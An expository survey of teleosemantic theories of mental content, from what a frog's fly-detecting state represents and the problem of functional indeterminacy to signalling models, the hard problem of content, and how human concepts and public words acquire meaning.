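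Price and Artiga doubt that the second condition is consistent with the rest of the theory. Schulte thinks it is consistent but produces the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. The problem seems to be that the condition favours more distant causes even when a nearer one is a good candidate. An animal that smells rotting meat responds to the meat by responding to molecules in the air. The condition implies that the animal's state represents the meat, but it is at least as natural to say that the state represents an odour. Schulte has proposed a modified theory to avoid such results.

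E. J. Green and Todd Ganson object to Neander's claim that a perceptual state can represent only what helps to cause it. When we watch a ball roll past, we seem to see one thing moving. Green argues that, on Neander's theory, our visual state represents only that something is in one place and then something is in the next. If so, Neander cannot say that the frog represents something as *moving*. Ganson's example is distance, which the visual system estimates partly from cues that tend to go with a certain distance but have no causal connection with it. In such cases the distance does not cause the visual state, so Neander cannot say that the state represents it. This is a serious objection, because distance is among the most important things we learn from vision.

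### What makes a frog snap

Philosophers became interested in frogs because of an experiment that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959. They recorded the activity of single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of its eye. Different fibres responded to different patterns, not just to brightness. One type fired strongly when a small dark object moved into view, but hardly at all when the general lighting changed or a whole background moved. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

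Jörg-Peter Ewert later moved cardboard shapes around a toad and counted how often it turned towards them. A strip moving lengthwise, as a worm does, made the toad turn often, but the same strip had little effect when it stood upright as it moved. Ewert also recorded from T5-2 neurons in the toad's midbrain, which fired in a similar pattern. Damage to another part of the brain, the thalamus, makes frogs and toads much less selective, and they may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

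These experiments show what makes a frog or a toad snap, but not whether a healthy frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has made a mistake. The frog has made a mistake if its state represents *a fly* or *food*, but not if it represents *something small, dark and moving*.

### Why selection leaves several answers

Functional indeterminacy is the charge that a history of selection supports several incompatible contents equally well. It has more than one source.

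Different properties can occur together. Fodor imagined a place where all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies there helps a frog exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things does, so we can describe the function of its visual system either way.

Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* shows that the match need not be perfect. Suppose ten specks pass a frog and it snaps at all of them. Eight are flies, which each add 5 units of fitness, and two are bits of dirt, which each subtract 1 unit through wasted effort.

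| What the state detects | Correct responses | False alarms | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 8 × 5 = 40 | 2 × −1 = −2 | 38 |
| Small, dark, moving things | 10 × 3.8 = 38 | None | 38 |

The average benefit of snapping at a speck is 3.8 units, because it includes the two failures. Both rows describe the same ten snaps, so they have the same total. We therefore cannot tell from the total benefit whether selection favoured a detector of flies or a detector of specks.

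Indeterminacy also arises because selection can favour every step in a causal process. Neander illustrates this with antelopes whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes shape. The new shape helps them absorb more oxygen, which lets them climb to higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. Selection favours the new shape because of all these effects, so it is hard to say that only one of them is its function.

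Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, divides the frog's success into eight steps, from the frog having a speck cross its field of vision to it digesting an insect and becoming more likely to reproduce. The speck's appearance explains why the frog snapped, and its nutritional value explains why snapping helped. Both would be part of the explanation even if many specks were inedible and much of the available food was neither small nor dark.

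Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that Millikan can exclude the light on the frog's retina as what the frog represents, because light does not feed frogs. This solves the distality problem, but it does not determine which of the insect's many properties the frog represents.

### Five accounts of the frog

The table compares the contents that Neander, Millikan, Nicholas Agar, Martínez and Artiga assign to the frog's state, supposing that the frog's ancestors ate only flies. Each of the last three columns shows whether the state would be true if a particular object caused it. Both pellets are small, dark and moving. The moth is large and pale, so probably only a frog with brain damage would snap at it.

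| Philosopher | Content | Plastic pellet | Edible pellet | Edible moth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | True | True | False |
| Millikan | Frog food | False | True | True |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | False | True | False |
| Martínez | A fly | False | False | False |
| Artiga | A fly | False | False | False |

Neander thinks that a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at plastic, because its visual system is doing what it evolved to do. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains that Neander accepts that people often make mistakes when nothing is wrong with their brains. Neander attributes these mistakes to learning and inference, whereas the frog's response is presumably innate. Her view allows for error but excludes most of the errors that matter to a frog, since a frog could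 starve while snapping at plastic all day without misrepresenting anything.

Millikan counts these snaps as errors, but her theory may make the content too specific, as the example of uninfected food showed. Martínez raises the same problem for male hoverflies, which chase shapes that might be females. Most females are fertile, so a fertile female is more likely to be nearby when a male's visual state occurs than when it does not. The state therefore carries information about fertile females in one ordinary sense, although Millikan denies this.

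Agar includes in the content all the properties that explain why selection favoured the frog's response. Artiga objects that the content would then be something like *a small, black, nutritious, non-poisonous and fitness-enhancing fly*, which is implausible. A theory can easily avoid indeterminacy if the contents it assigns don't have to be plausible. Neander's example is a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday.

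Martínez suggests asking why these properties occur together. Small, dark, moving things in the frog's environment are often nutritious because flies reproduce, and their offspring are also small, dark and nutritious. He concludes that the state represents *fly*, the natural kind whose reproduction keeps these properties together. He also requires that the mechanism that does this keep as few other properties together as possible. Otherwise, if the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, the frog might represent the Earth.

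Artiga thinks this is close to the truth but finds two problems. Martínez has no clear way to exclude the patterns of light that flies produce on the retina, since these also tend to occur with the other properties. He also doubts that all the things an animal can represent, such as redness, are natural kinds of this sort.

Artiga's own theory, like Millikan's, starts with the properties that explain the consumer's success, so it excludes the light. The state represents whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why the speck is small, winged and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is nutritious, so the state represents a fly.

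The theory works well for honeybees, which collect water to cool their hives. The water helps because it is a liquid, evaporates and has a cooling effect. It has all these properties because it is water, so the bees represent water. Scientists also describe the bees' behaviour in terms of water.

This account works less well for animals that eat many kinds of things. Dragonflies have neurons that respond to small moving targets and help them catch their prey about 95% of the time. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the neurons would represent mosquitoes. But they also eat aphids, leafhoppers and other insects, so the content becomes *a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper*, and so on. Artiga accepts this and says that "there is a bug" is a good approximation. However, if a new kind of insect arrived and fed dragonflies just as well, their neurons would misrepresent it, at least at first.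 Calling this a mistake does not seem to help explain the dragonflies' behaviour.

### Could several contents be right?

Bergman thinks the frog's state has several contents, and argued in 2021 that this best explains why philosophers cannot agree about it. Some want content to make sense of behaviour, and it makes sense for a frog to snap at food. Others want content to reflect what an animal can tell apart, and a frog cannot tell food from other specks. Since both ideas are reasonable, Bergman saw no neutral way to choose. Daniel Dennett also regards such indeterminacy as harmless, and Papineau once accepted it for animals without beliefs and desires.

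This indeterminacy has limits, since nobody thinks the frog represents distant helicopters. Bergman imagines a sentence that is indeterminate between "There is a fly over there" and "There is a small, dark, moving thing over there". A talking frog could still use such a sentence to decide what to do.

He first compared the frog's state to vague words like "bald", which are useful though imprecise. By 2024 he had come to doubt the comparison. "Bald" seems to have no sharp boundary between the precise meanings it might have and those it could not, whereas the frog's state definitely meets the conditions for each of its contents.

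Bergman's later argument depends on what we want from content: a standard of correctness, a way to make sense of behaviour, and information about what a state indicates. He thinks several compatible contents can provide these together. When a frog snaps at plastic, its state is correct as a representation of a speck but incorrect as a representation of an insect. We learn more about what the state indicates from the speck content, while the insect content makes better sense of what the frog does.

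The argument from disagreement is weak, since philosophers also disagree about questions that have answers. The later argument is better. Once we know what causes the frog's state and why snapping helped its ancestors, it is unclear what more we would learn by finding out which candidate is *the* content. But Bergman's view conflicts with our usual idea that a representation is simply true or false, because it lets the frog's state be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. His basic theory also allows the state to represent an image on the retina, which hardly anyone finds plausible, and he leaves open whether to accept this or add a condition that excludes it.

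Millikan earlier claimed that the frog's state means food, but Bergman cites a recent discussion of hers as taking a different approach.

Human beliefs are a harder case for this view. When Joan believes that there is a cat in the garden, her belief does not also seem to be a belief that there is a cat-shaped pattern of light. Bergman agrees that beliefs mostly have determinate contents, and argued in 2021 that the way we use beliefs in inference makes their contents determinate.

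### Mistakes an animal can correct

Fodor noticed a difference between frogs and people. A frog will go on snapping at pellets forever, but a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can find out and do better next time. Buckner uses this difference to define a kind of content that depends on where an animal's learning is heading:

*A state represents whatever learning from failed predictions would be likely to make it a better indicator of, if the animal revised it at all.*

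When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so a theory based on her past learning might imply that her concept covered both. But she was likely to learn the difference, as most children do. On Buckner's theory, this means her concept was already about cats, and she was wrong to apply it to the tiger.

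Explaining content by mistakes may seem circular, since a mistake is a failure to match some content. Buckner replies that the learner need not compare her state with its final content. Someone who mistakes a decoy for a duck expects to hear quacking, and when she hears none, she has reason to revise her concept of ducks. Buckner assumes that states representing simple features such as quacking get their content in some more basic way. The theory also does not require the future to affect the present, because it refers only to how the animal is now likely to learn.

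Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber ran an experiment with ravens that shows how scientists might test for such content. Ravens hide their food differently when another raven is watching. They might represent that the other bird can see them, or they might only react to the direction of its head and eyes. The researchers first taught ravens to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding. The ravens then hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven they could not see. They behaved as if they were being watched. There was no gaze to react to, so Buckner concludes that they represented seeing.

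The result is evidence that the ravens did not depend on gaze alone. It is weaker evidence that they had the concept of seeing, since they may have learned to connect peepholes with the loss of food. Buckner suggests that they applied what they knew about visible competitors to the peephole because both situations predicted the same outcomes.

According to Buckner, frogs and magnetic bacteria do not have this kind of content, because they cannot revise responses that fail. He allows that they may have simpler kinds, so his theory does not specify what the frog's state represents.

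For people, the theory depends on facts about future learning that may be hard to determine. Tigers belong to the cat family, and if everyone kept telling the girl that they were big cats, she might settle on a concept that included them. What she said at the zoo would then have been true. Buckner can say that the most likely course of learning in her actual environment determines what her concept includes. But then what she was thinking depends partly on how other people were likely to talk to her later.

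### Can scientists' descriptions settle it?

Neander hoped that science would decide between theories of content. She argued that if scientists attribute the same contents to an animal's states as a theory does, this helps to confirm the theory. She thought that neuroscientists' explanations of how toads catch prey supported hers.

*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) disputes this. Scientists' descriptions could provide a test only if they were consistent, and they often are not. For example, moths' ears contain A2 cells, which respond to the sounds bats make. One study describes these cells as responding to bats' echolocation calls, another says they represent the risk of predation, and a third mentions only ultrasound.

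Philosophers sometimes try to work out which content a scientific explanation needs, but this can be circular. Neander observed that scientists explain the toad's behaviour by saying that worm-like shapes, not prey as such, cause its T5-2 neurons to fire. She concluded that the neurons represent worm-like shapes. This follows only if a state can represent only what it is causally sensitive to, which is a claim of Neander's own theory. Millikan could accept the scientists' whole explanation and still hold that the neurons represent food.

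*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews several uses of the word "representation" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. In the loosest sense, a state represents anything it carries information about. Certain cells in the visual cortex represent, in this sense, an edge in an image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, all at the same time. This sense also does not identify errors. If someone puts on glasses that flip everything she sees, her visual states carry just as much information as before, even though she reaches in the wrong direction. A scientist who uses the word this way may have no view about whether the frog represents flies or specks.

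Although the argument against Neander's test is convincing, science can still constrain theories of content. Ewert's experiments show that *something small, dark and moving* is a poor description of what toads respond to, since the direction a strip points strongly affects their response. Experiments can also show whether an animal learns from its failures, which we need to know to apply Buckner's theory. But they cannot show whether content depends on what causes a state, how the state helped the animal's ancestors, or how the animal will learn.

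The philosopher Frances Egan concludes, more radically, that the contents scientists attribute depend on what they are trying to explain. A scientist studying a moth's hearing will naturally mention ultrasound, while one studying how moths survive will mention bats. Bergman agrees that scientists' interests affect which content they mention, but thinks the moth's state really has more than one content.

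## Which systems represent anything at all

Philosophers who disagree over what a frog's state represents assume that it represents something. But plants and bacteria also have internal states that selection has shaped and that help them survive. A theory of content may need to exclude some of these states without limiting content to human beings.

### Robust and stabilised outcomes

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) proposes varitel semantics, a theory meant for unconscious states like those that guide a reaching hand, not for beliefs and desires. On this theory, a system's internal states represent things if the system robustly produces some outcome, if a history of selection, learning or survival has stabilised that outcome, and if the system achieves it by exploiting relations between its internal states and the world.

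An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different external conditions. If a person is reaching for a target and an experimenter secretly moves it during her eye movement, she adjusts her hand and still touches it. A ball that constantly shook itself would also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this outcome would not be robust, because the ball would shake whatever happened.

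An outcome is stabilised if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. Shea restricts the explanation to natural selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of an individual organism, because looser definitions include too much. For example, a leaking gas hose might go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not its function. A better example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of certain harmful chemicals, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It has survived to tumble again partly because earlier tumbles took it away from danger.

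Since learning and survival can both establish functions, Swampman would soon acquire some. Shea illustrates this with two monkeys also created by lightning. One grasps any grape it sees, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. At first, neither is making a mistake in any real sense. But once grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and reinforced the habit, it fails when it misses a grape.

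Robustness and stabilisation often go together because selection and learning tend to make useful outcomes more reliable. But they are not enough for representation. For example, animals have backup mechanisms which ensure that all the traits needed to be male develop together. Selection has made this outcome robust, yet the mechanisms need not represent anything.

### Exploiting correlation and structure

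Shea illustrates the use of internal states with a simple robot that moves along a line to a charging point. One internal quantity, *r*, varies with the robot's position. Another, *t*, is set to the charger's position when the robot first happens to recharge there. The robot subtracts *r* from *t* and drives its wheels at a speed that depends on the result. If the charger is at 10 and the robot is at 4, the difference is 6, so it moves forward. If someone puts it down at 14, the difference is −4, so it moves back.

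Suppose a fault makes *r* read 2 too high. The robot stops at 8, where *r* reads 10, and fails to recharge. We can explain this failure by saying that *r* misrepresented the robot's position. For Shea, the purpose of content is to explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

The robot exploits correlation. One thing's being *F* carries correlational information about another's being *G* if P(*G* | *F*) ≠ P(*G*). Unlike information in Dretske's sense, *F* need not guarantee *G*. But the correlation must hold for the same reason wherever the system relies on it. A certain shade of green might be a sign of harmful bacteria in meat and, coincidentally, of a natural poison in leaves. Someone who learned to avoid green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by luck.

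Shea holds that a state's content comes from correlations that explain success without the help of a further correlation. Suppose there is a lamp at one end of the line, so that *r* correlates with brightness as well as position. Brightness helps explain how the robot reaches the charger only because brightness correlates with position, so on this view *r* represents position. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents a nutritious flying object, since detecting small black things helps frogs only because such things are usually nutritious.

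The other relation Shea discusses is structural correspondence, which connects a whole set of states with a set of things, as a map corresponds to a town. If *f* assigns a place to each point on the map, then a relation *V* between points corresponds to a relation *H* between places when, for any two points *a* and *b*:

*V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b)).*

Rats seem to use a correspondence like this to find their way. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular location, so its firing correlates with that location. But cells for neighbouring locations also tend to activate one another, even when the rat is resting. Before the rat sets off towards food, the cells fire in a sequence that matches the route it is about to take, and current evidence suggests that rats plan routes this way. If a rat follows the shortest sequence, it will take a short route,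 because cells that activate one another correspond to places that are close together.

Structural correspondences are easy to find, so most of them cannot matter to meaning. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, and we can always define some relation between the three calls that has the same pattern. But the monkeys respond to each call separately, not to any such relation, so this correspondence contributes nothing to what the calls mean.

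### Calculating the content of a signal

A signal can be useful in more than one situation, to different degrees. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) represent this with a list of numbers called a functional content vector.

Imagine a scout and a forager that share whatever food the forager finds. Each morning there is clover in the meadow, daisies in the meadow, or blossom in the wood, all equally likely. The scout can see which it is, but the forager can only hear the scout's signal. The table gives the payoff to each of them.

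| What is there | Forager goes to the meadow | Forager goes to the wood |
|---|---|---|
| Clover in the meadow | 5 | 0 |
| Daisies in the meadow | 4 | 0 |
| Blossom in the wood | 0 | 9 |

If the forager ignored all signals, it would get 3 on average whether it always went to the meadow or always went to the wood, so the baseline is 3. Suppose the scout gives signal A when there is clover or daisies and signal B when there is blossom, and the forager goes to the meadow on hearing A and to the wood on B. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so selection can keep this arrangement in place.

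When the forager responds to A, it gains 5 − 3 = 2 over the baseline if there is clover and 4 − 3 = 1 if there are daisies. Clover and daisies are equally likely when A occurs, so we multiply each gain by ½, which gives 1 and ½. We then divide both by their total, 1½, so that they add up to 1. Since A never occurs when there is blossom, A's functional content is (2/3, 1/3, 0). If the scout's and forager's gains differed, we would use the smaller one in each case.

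Given signal A, the probabilities of the three situations are (1/2, 1/2, 0). These are what we can infer from the signal, whereas the functional content vector measures how much each situation contributes to keeping the signal in use.

The verbal summaries in Shea and colleagues' paper seem to give the better account of when a signal is correct. On these, signal A means that there is clover *or* daisies in the meadow, so it is true on either kind of morning and false if the scout gives it by mistake when there is only blossom in the wood. The paper also writes the actual situation as a vector, so a morning with daisies is (0, 1, 0), and one could instead call a signal correct to the degree that its content vector gives weight to the actual situation. A would then be two-thirds correct when there is clover and one-third correct when there are daisies, but never wholly correct, even though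 it always sends the forager to the right place.

Functional content also makes sense of deception. In one of the paper's models, males use a costly signal to advertise their quality, but half of these signals come from low-quality males. In terms of probability, the signal leaves both high and low quality possible. But responding to it leaves both the male and the female better off than the baseline only if the male is of high quality. The signal therefore means that the male is of high quality, which is false half the time.

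### Bacteria and plants

Tyler Burge thinks that theories based on functions attribute representations to far too many systems, including bacteria and plants. His objection concerns explanation. We can explain why a bacterium tumbles by saying what its sensors respond to and how this response helped its ancestors. Adding that it accurately represents danger seems to explain nothing more. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, quote Burge as separating biological explanations of "sensory registration and function" from psychological explanations, which centre on accuracy.

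Varitel semantics does not obviously avoid this objection. Shea uses *E. coli* as an example of robustness and stabilisation occurring together. He also counts an outcome as robust when a plant responds to several signs of the season and then scatters its seeds in every direction, so that some land in a gap in the forest. Such organisms might still fail to represent anything if their internal states do not exploit relations to the world in the right way. Shea adds that robustness comes in degrees and that less robust outcomes leave less for content to explain. This is a partial concession to Burge, because it allows some representations to have very little explanatory value.

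Artiga accepts that simple organisms have representations. If our best naturalistic theories imply that representation is widespread, he thinks we should believe them rather than assume that only complex brains can represent. This argument would be more convincing if the theories had strong independent support, but philosophers judge them partly by whether they pick out the right systems.

Peter Schulte instead adds the requirement that perceptual representations come from systems with perceptual constancy, which Burge himself treats as a mark of perception. Perceptual constancy is the ability to keep track of a feature of an object while the stimulation it produces changes. When a friend walks away from Joan, his image on her retina shrinks, but he does not seem to get smaller. The requirement makes sense because if many different patterns of light produce the same state, the distant object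 explains Joan's behaviour better than any one pattern does. A bacterium that only reacts to chemicals touching its surface would not qualify.

Patrick Butlin objects that a very simple sensor can produce a representation if the system that uses its output, the consumer, is sophisticated enough. He therefore requires an active consumer, one that helps determine what to do and is not merely triggered by the signal. Suppose an animal has a simple internal thermometer. If heat always makes the animal pant, the thermometer's state may be only a trigger. But if the animal might drink, look for shade or carry on hunting, depending on its other needs, it is more useful to think of the state as representing that the animal is hot.

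Butlin's requirement fits better with the reason for attributing content, since a state that can lead to many actions is hard to describe as a trigger for any one of them. But the requirement is unlikely to give a sharp boundary, because consumers can be more or less active.

### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin set a much stricter standard for representation than Schulte or Butlin. They grant that natural selection can explain why a frog responds to flies, but they deny that this makes any of the frog's states true or false. They call the task of explaining truth conditions in naturalistic terms the "hard problem of content" and think teleosemantics fails to solve it.

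*Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* (Slors 2015) explains that, on this line of thought, feeding yourself successfully is not the same as getting things right. A frog's response is directed at a fly, but the frog does not take the fly to be food, because it has no concepts for contrasting food with other things. Hutto and his collaborators call this directedness ur-intentionality. They believe content appeared only with social and cultural practices.

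Mann and Pain find two demands in the argument. The first is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false. They agree that a state does not meet this demand just by having the function of maintaining a correlation. But on Millikan's theory, a signal is false if it fails to match the condition its consumers rely on, whatever it usually correlates with. A signal can even be true by accident, for example if a misfiring neuron signals a fly when one happens to be there.

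The second demand is that a state present its object in a particular way, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" present Venus in different ways. Mann and Pain reply that truth does not require this, and that Millikan has another explanation of how someone can fail to realise that two names refer to the same thing.

Mann and Pain also consider an example from John Haugeland. A species of bird lives among butterflies, some of which are poisonous, and most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, but a quirk of their visual system makes them also avoid harmless butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes. Haugeland argues that we cannot say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, since this is how its members normally respond. For him, a creature that represents objectively must be committed to treating objects as having consistent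 features. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might itself depend on functions. A more direct reply is that, on Millikan's theory, the birds' state presumably means that a butterfly is poisonous, because avoiding butterflies helped only when they were poisonous. Every bird of the species would then be wrong about whether the striped butterflies are poisonous, but not about their colour.

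Mann and Pain suspect that the disagreement about truth may be merely verbal, since both sides accept that the frog's signals correspond to flies and can fail to do so. This seems right, unless Hutto and Myin can say what else truth requires. Hutto and Myin also have to explain how creatures without contentful thoughts could have developed the practices that produced content. Slors describes this as a task for theories of cultural evolution.

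### Is content only a gloss?

Frances Egan accepts that the internal states Shea describes are real and explain behaviour, but denies that their contents explain it. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, points out that the frog's state correlates objectively with all its candidate contents. Shea favours the content "nutritious flying object" because it gives the most direct explanation of how the frog gets nutrients. In Egan's view, this shows only that we like simple explanations, and our preferences cannot determine what a state represents in a naturalistic theory.

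Shea replies that explanatory relations are part of the world. Egan answers that we can still explain the frog's success by describing its internal states, what they correlate with and what they cause. She regards talk of representation as a convenient gloss on this explanation. Shea thinks the remaining dispute is about the label "representation", but Egan disagrees because she thinks the explanation is complete without attributing any content to the states.

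Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends content using Egan's standards. Egan holds that content is part of a scientific theory only if scientists distinguish states partly by their contents and a natural relation, not convenience, determines those contents. She thinks scientists instead distinguish states by the mathematical functions those states compute.

Heemskerk's counterexample is a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described faces with 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. They found that some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds perform the same calculation. Each cell multiplies the numbers describing a face by its own weights and adds up the results. In a simplified case where a face has a shape value of 2 and an appearance value of 3, a cell with weights (1, 0)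 gives 2 and a cell with weights (0, 1) gives 3. To understand how the cells contribute to recognising faces, we need to know what the numbers stand for as well as how the cells combine them.

Changing what a cell responds to would also affect the animal, either by disrupting its ability to recognise faces or by changing how it recognises them, but only if the rest of the brain can use the information the cell carries. Chang and Tsao accurately reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells, so researchers can extract this information. Heemskerk acknowledges that further testing is needed to establish whether the monkey's brain extracts it too.

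The example shows that the mathematics alone leaves out something important. It is weaker evidence that the missing part is content, because Egan already includes correlations with the outside world in the scientific theory, so she could distinguish the two kinds of cell by what they correlate with. Refuting her would require a case in which scientists explain something by saying that a state is *incorrect*, and could not explain it equally well by saying that a usual correlation has failed.

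### How representation could begin

If some states have content, there must have been a time when none did. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the main philosophical theories of mind, including teleosemantics, cannot explain how representation first arose. Teleosemantics appeals to natural selection, which presupposes no representations, but it applies only to states that other parts of an organism already use in an organised way to guide behaviour. In Wu's view, this organisation is already representational, so the theory assumes what it is meant to explain. Wu raises a similar objection to Shea's requirement that a state belong to the right kind of system.

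Models of signalling suggest how content could arise without assuming that anything already has it. Shea and colleagues note that evolution can lead populations to stable signalling systems. In these models, a signal has no functional content until selection maintains the way senders and receivers use it. Senders must already be able to detect something and receivers must be able to act, but a chemical reaction that happens to affect a cell's movement could meet both conditions without representing anything. If this reaction helps the cell survive and reproduce, selection can preserve it and so give it a function.

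Wu could answer that this is not the kind of representation at issue. Wu is asking about states whose use depends on what they are about, and whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. In the scout and forager model, a forager misled by a false signal goes hungry, but nothing registers that the signal was false. A child who calls a tiger a "big kitty", by contrast, can find out that she was wrong.

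## From simple signals to human concepts and public words

Beavers, bees and frogs produce signals about things that fed or endangered their ancestors, but much of what people think about never fed or endangered theirs. Christopher Peacocke raised this difficulty for teleosemantics in 1992, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most serious objection to such theories.

### Why some thoughts are hard to explain

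Some thoughts are hard to explain by selection, for different reasons. Democracy and microwave ovens are too recent to have shaped human brains. Quarks have always affected everyone, but everything contains them, so detecting their presence could not have given any ancestor an advantage. Tomorrow's weather has not happened yet and unicorns have never existed, so neither can have caused anything. Some stars are too far away for anything that happens there to affect us, yet a belief about all stars is partly about them.

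No rival theory has solved these problems either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no naturalistic theory yet clearly explains how people think about democracy, or even carburettors. But teleosemanticists may face a special difficulty, because they explain content by past benefits.

### New functions without new selection

An octopus can change its skin to match whatever it is sitting on. Suppose one settles on a green plastic crate, which no octopus has ever done before. Selection favoured the mechanism that changes the skin, so the mechanism has what Millikan calls a direct function. This function is relational because it is to match the skin to the surroundings, not to produce any particular colour. On the crate, the mechanism acquires the adapted function of turning the skin green. The green pattern has the derived function of hiding the octopus. It gets this function from the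 mechanism, which hides octopuses by producing such patterns.

In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff (2025) applies the same steps to a person who hears about democracy for the first time.

| Kind of function | Octopus on a green crate | Joan hearing about democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The skin mechanism: to match the surroundings | The concept-forming mechanism: to form a concept of whatever she has encountered |
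| Adapted | The skin mechanism: to turn the skin green | The concept-forming mechanism: to form a concept of democracy |
| Derived | The green pattern: to hide the octopus | The new concept: to collect and store information about democracies |

Garson doubts that derived functions can explain human concepts such as communism. A bee can report nectar in a new place by varying the angle and length of its dance, but no such variation would let it report communism. Roloff replies that the dance is limited because its direct function concerns only nectar, and that a mechanism with a more general direct function could produce a much wider range of new contents.

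This seems right, and it shows that novelty alone is not a problem. But Roloff's example leaves out a difficult step. Joan encounters a teacher talking, perhaps about elections. Something has to make her new concept about democracy rather than elections or the teacher's voice, and the general idea of an adapted function does not explain what.

Papineau has suggested that learning is a form of selection, in which case newly learned beliefs could have direct functions. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, argues that this works for few human beliefs. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a button pecks it more and more often, which looks like selection. But someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually just comes to believe it. No rival beliefs compete, and nothing multiplies because it was useful. Derived functions are more promising, because they require only that selection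 favoured the mechanism that forms beliefs.

### Putting familiar parts together

A man who wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree has a desire probably nobody has had before. But he has often wanted to pick up his phone or sit under a tree, and he has often succeeded. If these simpler desires have content, each concept in them makes a regular contribution to that content, and the concept can make the same contribution to a new desire.

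This greatly reduces what history has to explain. Someone with concepts of ten objects and five relations could form 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 thoughts that relate one object to another. Past successes would need to fix only the fifteen concepts and the rule for combining them. The rule is essential because the thought that a phone is under a tree uses the same concepts as the thought that a tree is under a phone.

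Kingsbury objects that functions do not combine in the way contents do. If a blade, a cog and a handle from different machines came together by accident and formed a device that opens cans, each part would still have a function, but the device as a whole would have none. Similarly, a belief would not have a function just because its concepts did. Kingsbury allows that the belief might still get its content from the contents of its concepts.

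Derived functions offer a better answer. The man's brain has mechanisms for building desires, and selection presumably favoured these mechanisms because the desires they built often led to useful results. His desire is therefore not an accidental assembly. It can derive its function from the mechanisms that built it, while its parts determine what it is a desire for.

It is still unclear how each part gets its own content. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, a short survey of her work, Millikan says that whole representations come first and that "term references are abstracted from truth conditions". But the shuffled interpretation of Tib, Rex and Vix gave every sentence the right truth condition while changing what every word referred to. So the truth conditions of the man's thoughts cannot be enough to show that one of his concepts is about phones. Millikan also needs a connection between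 that concept and phones.

### Concepts without definitions

For Millikan, having a concept of something involves being able to recognise it when one meets it again. She is mainly concerned with concepts of what she calls substances, which include individuals (Joan's cat), kinds (cats) and stuffs (sugar). Joan might recognise her cat by its markings, its miaow or the noise of the cat flap. Recognising it lets her use what she learned about it yesterday, such as that it scratches. None of these ways of recognising the cat defines her concept, and any of them can mislead her.

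Joan's ability must count as an ability to recognise cats even if it sometimes leads her to mistake a fox for one. Millikan explains this through the history of the mechanisms that produce such abilities. Selection may have favoured one mechanism for learning to recognise faces and another for learning to recognise kinds of animal. When the second mechanism works on cats, the ability it produces acquires the function of recognising cats. Joan's concept then applies to cats, whatever she believes about them.

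This could help with the qua problem, which led Devitt and Sterelny to concede that whoever introduces a word needs a general category such as *animal*. If people have a mechanism for recognising kinds of animal, its history could supply the category without the speaker having to think of it first. The mechanism would still have to single out cats rather than mammals or tabbies, and psychologists would have to confirm that it exists. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, her 1995 reply to his objection, Millikan admits that we know little about the general principles by which concepts develop.

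Millikan also thinks that hearing a sentence about cats is a way of receiving information about cats, less reliable than seeing them but the same in principle. Someone who can recognise a word can therefore collect information about a thing she could never identify in person. This helps explain how students can learn in minutes a scientific concept that took generations to develop. It also suggests how Joan's concept could be about democracy when she has only heard a teacher talk about it. This explanation of Joan's concept works only if the word "democracy" already has a content.

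### Words that survive because they are useful

Millikan treats words and grammatical forms as devices that people copy from one another. Speakers keep using a form because it serves their purposes, and hearers keep responding to it in the usual way because this serves theirs. If nobody ever obeyed orders, people would stop giving them, and if obeying never benefited anyone, people would stop obeying. A form's stabilising function, in Millikan's terminology, is the effect that keeps speakers and hearers cooperating. The imperative's function is to get hearers to comply, and the indicative's is to produce true beliefs.

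A form need not succeed most of the time. A child may keep nagging for sweets after many refusals because nagging occasionally works.

The function of a sentence can also differ from the purpose of the person who says it. If Joan's brother lies to her by saying that the cat is in the garden, his purpose is to give her a false belief. The sentence's function is still to produce a true belief, and the lie works only because Joan responds to it as she would to an honest report.

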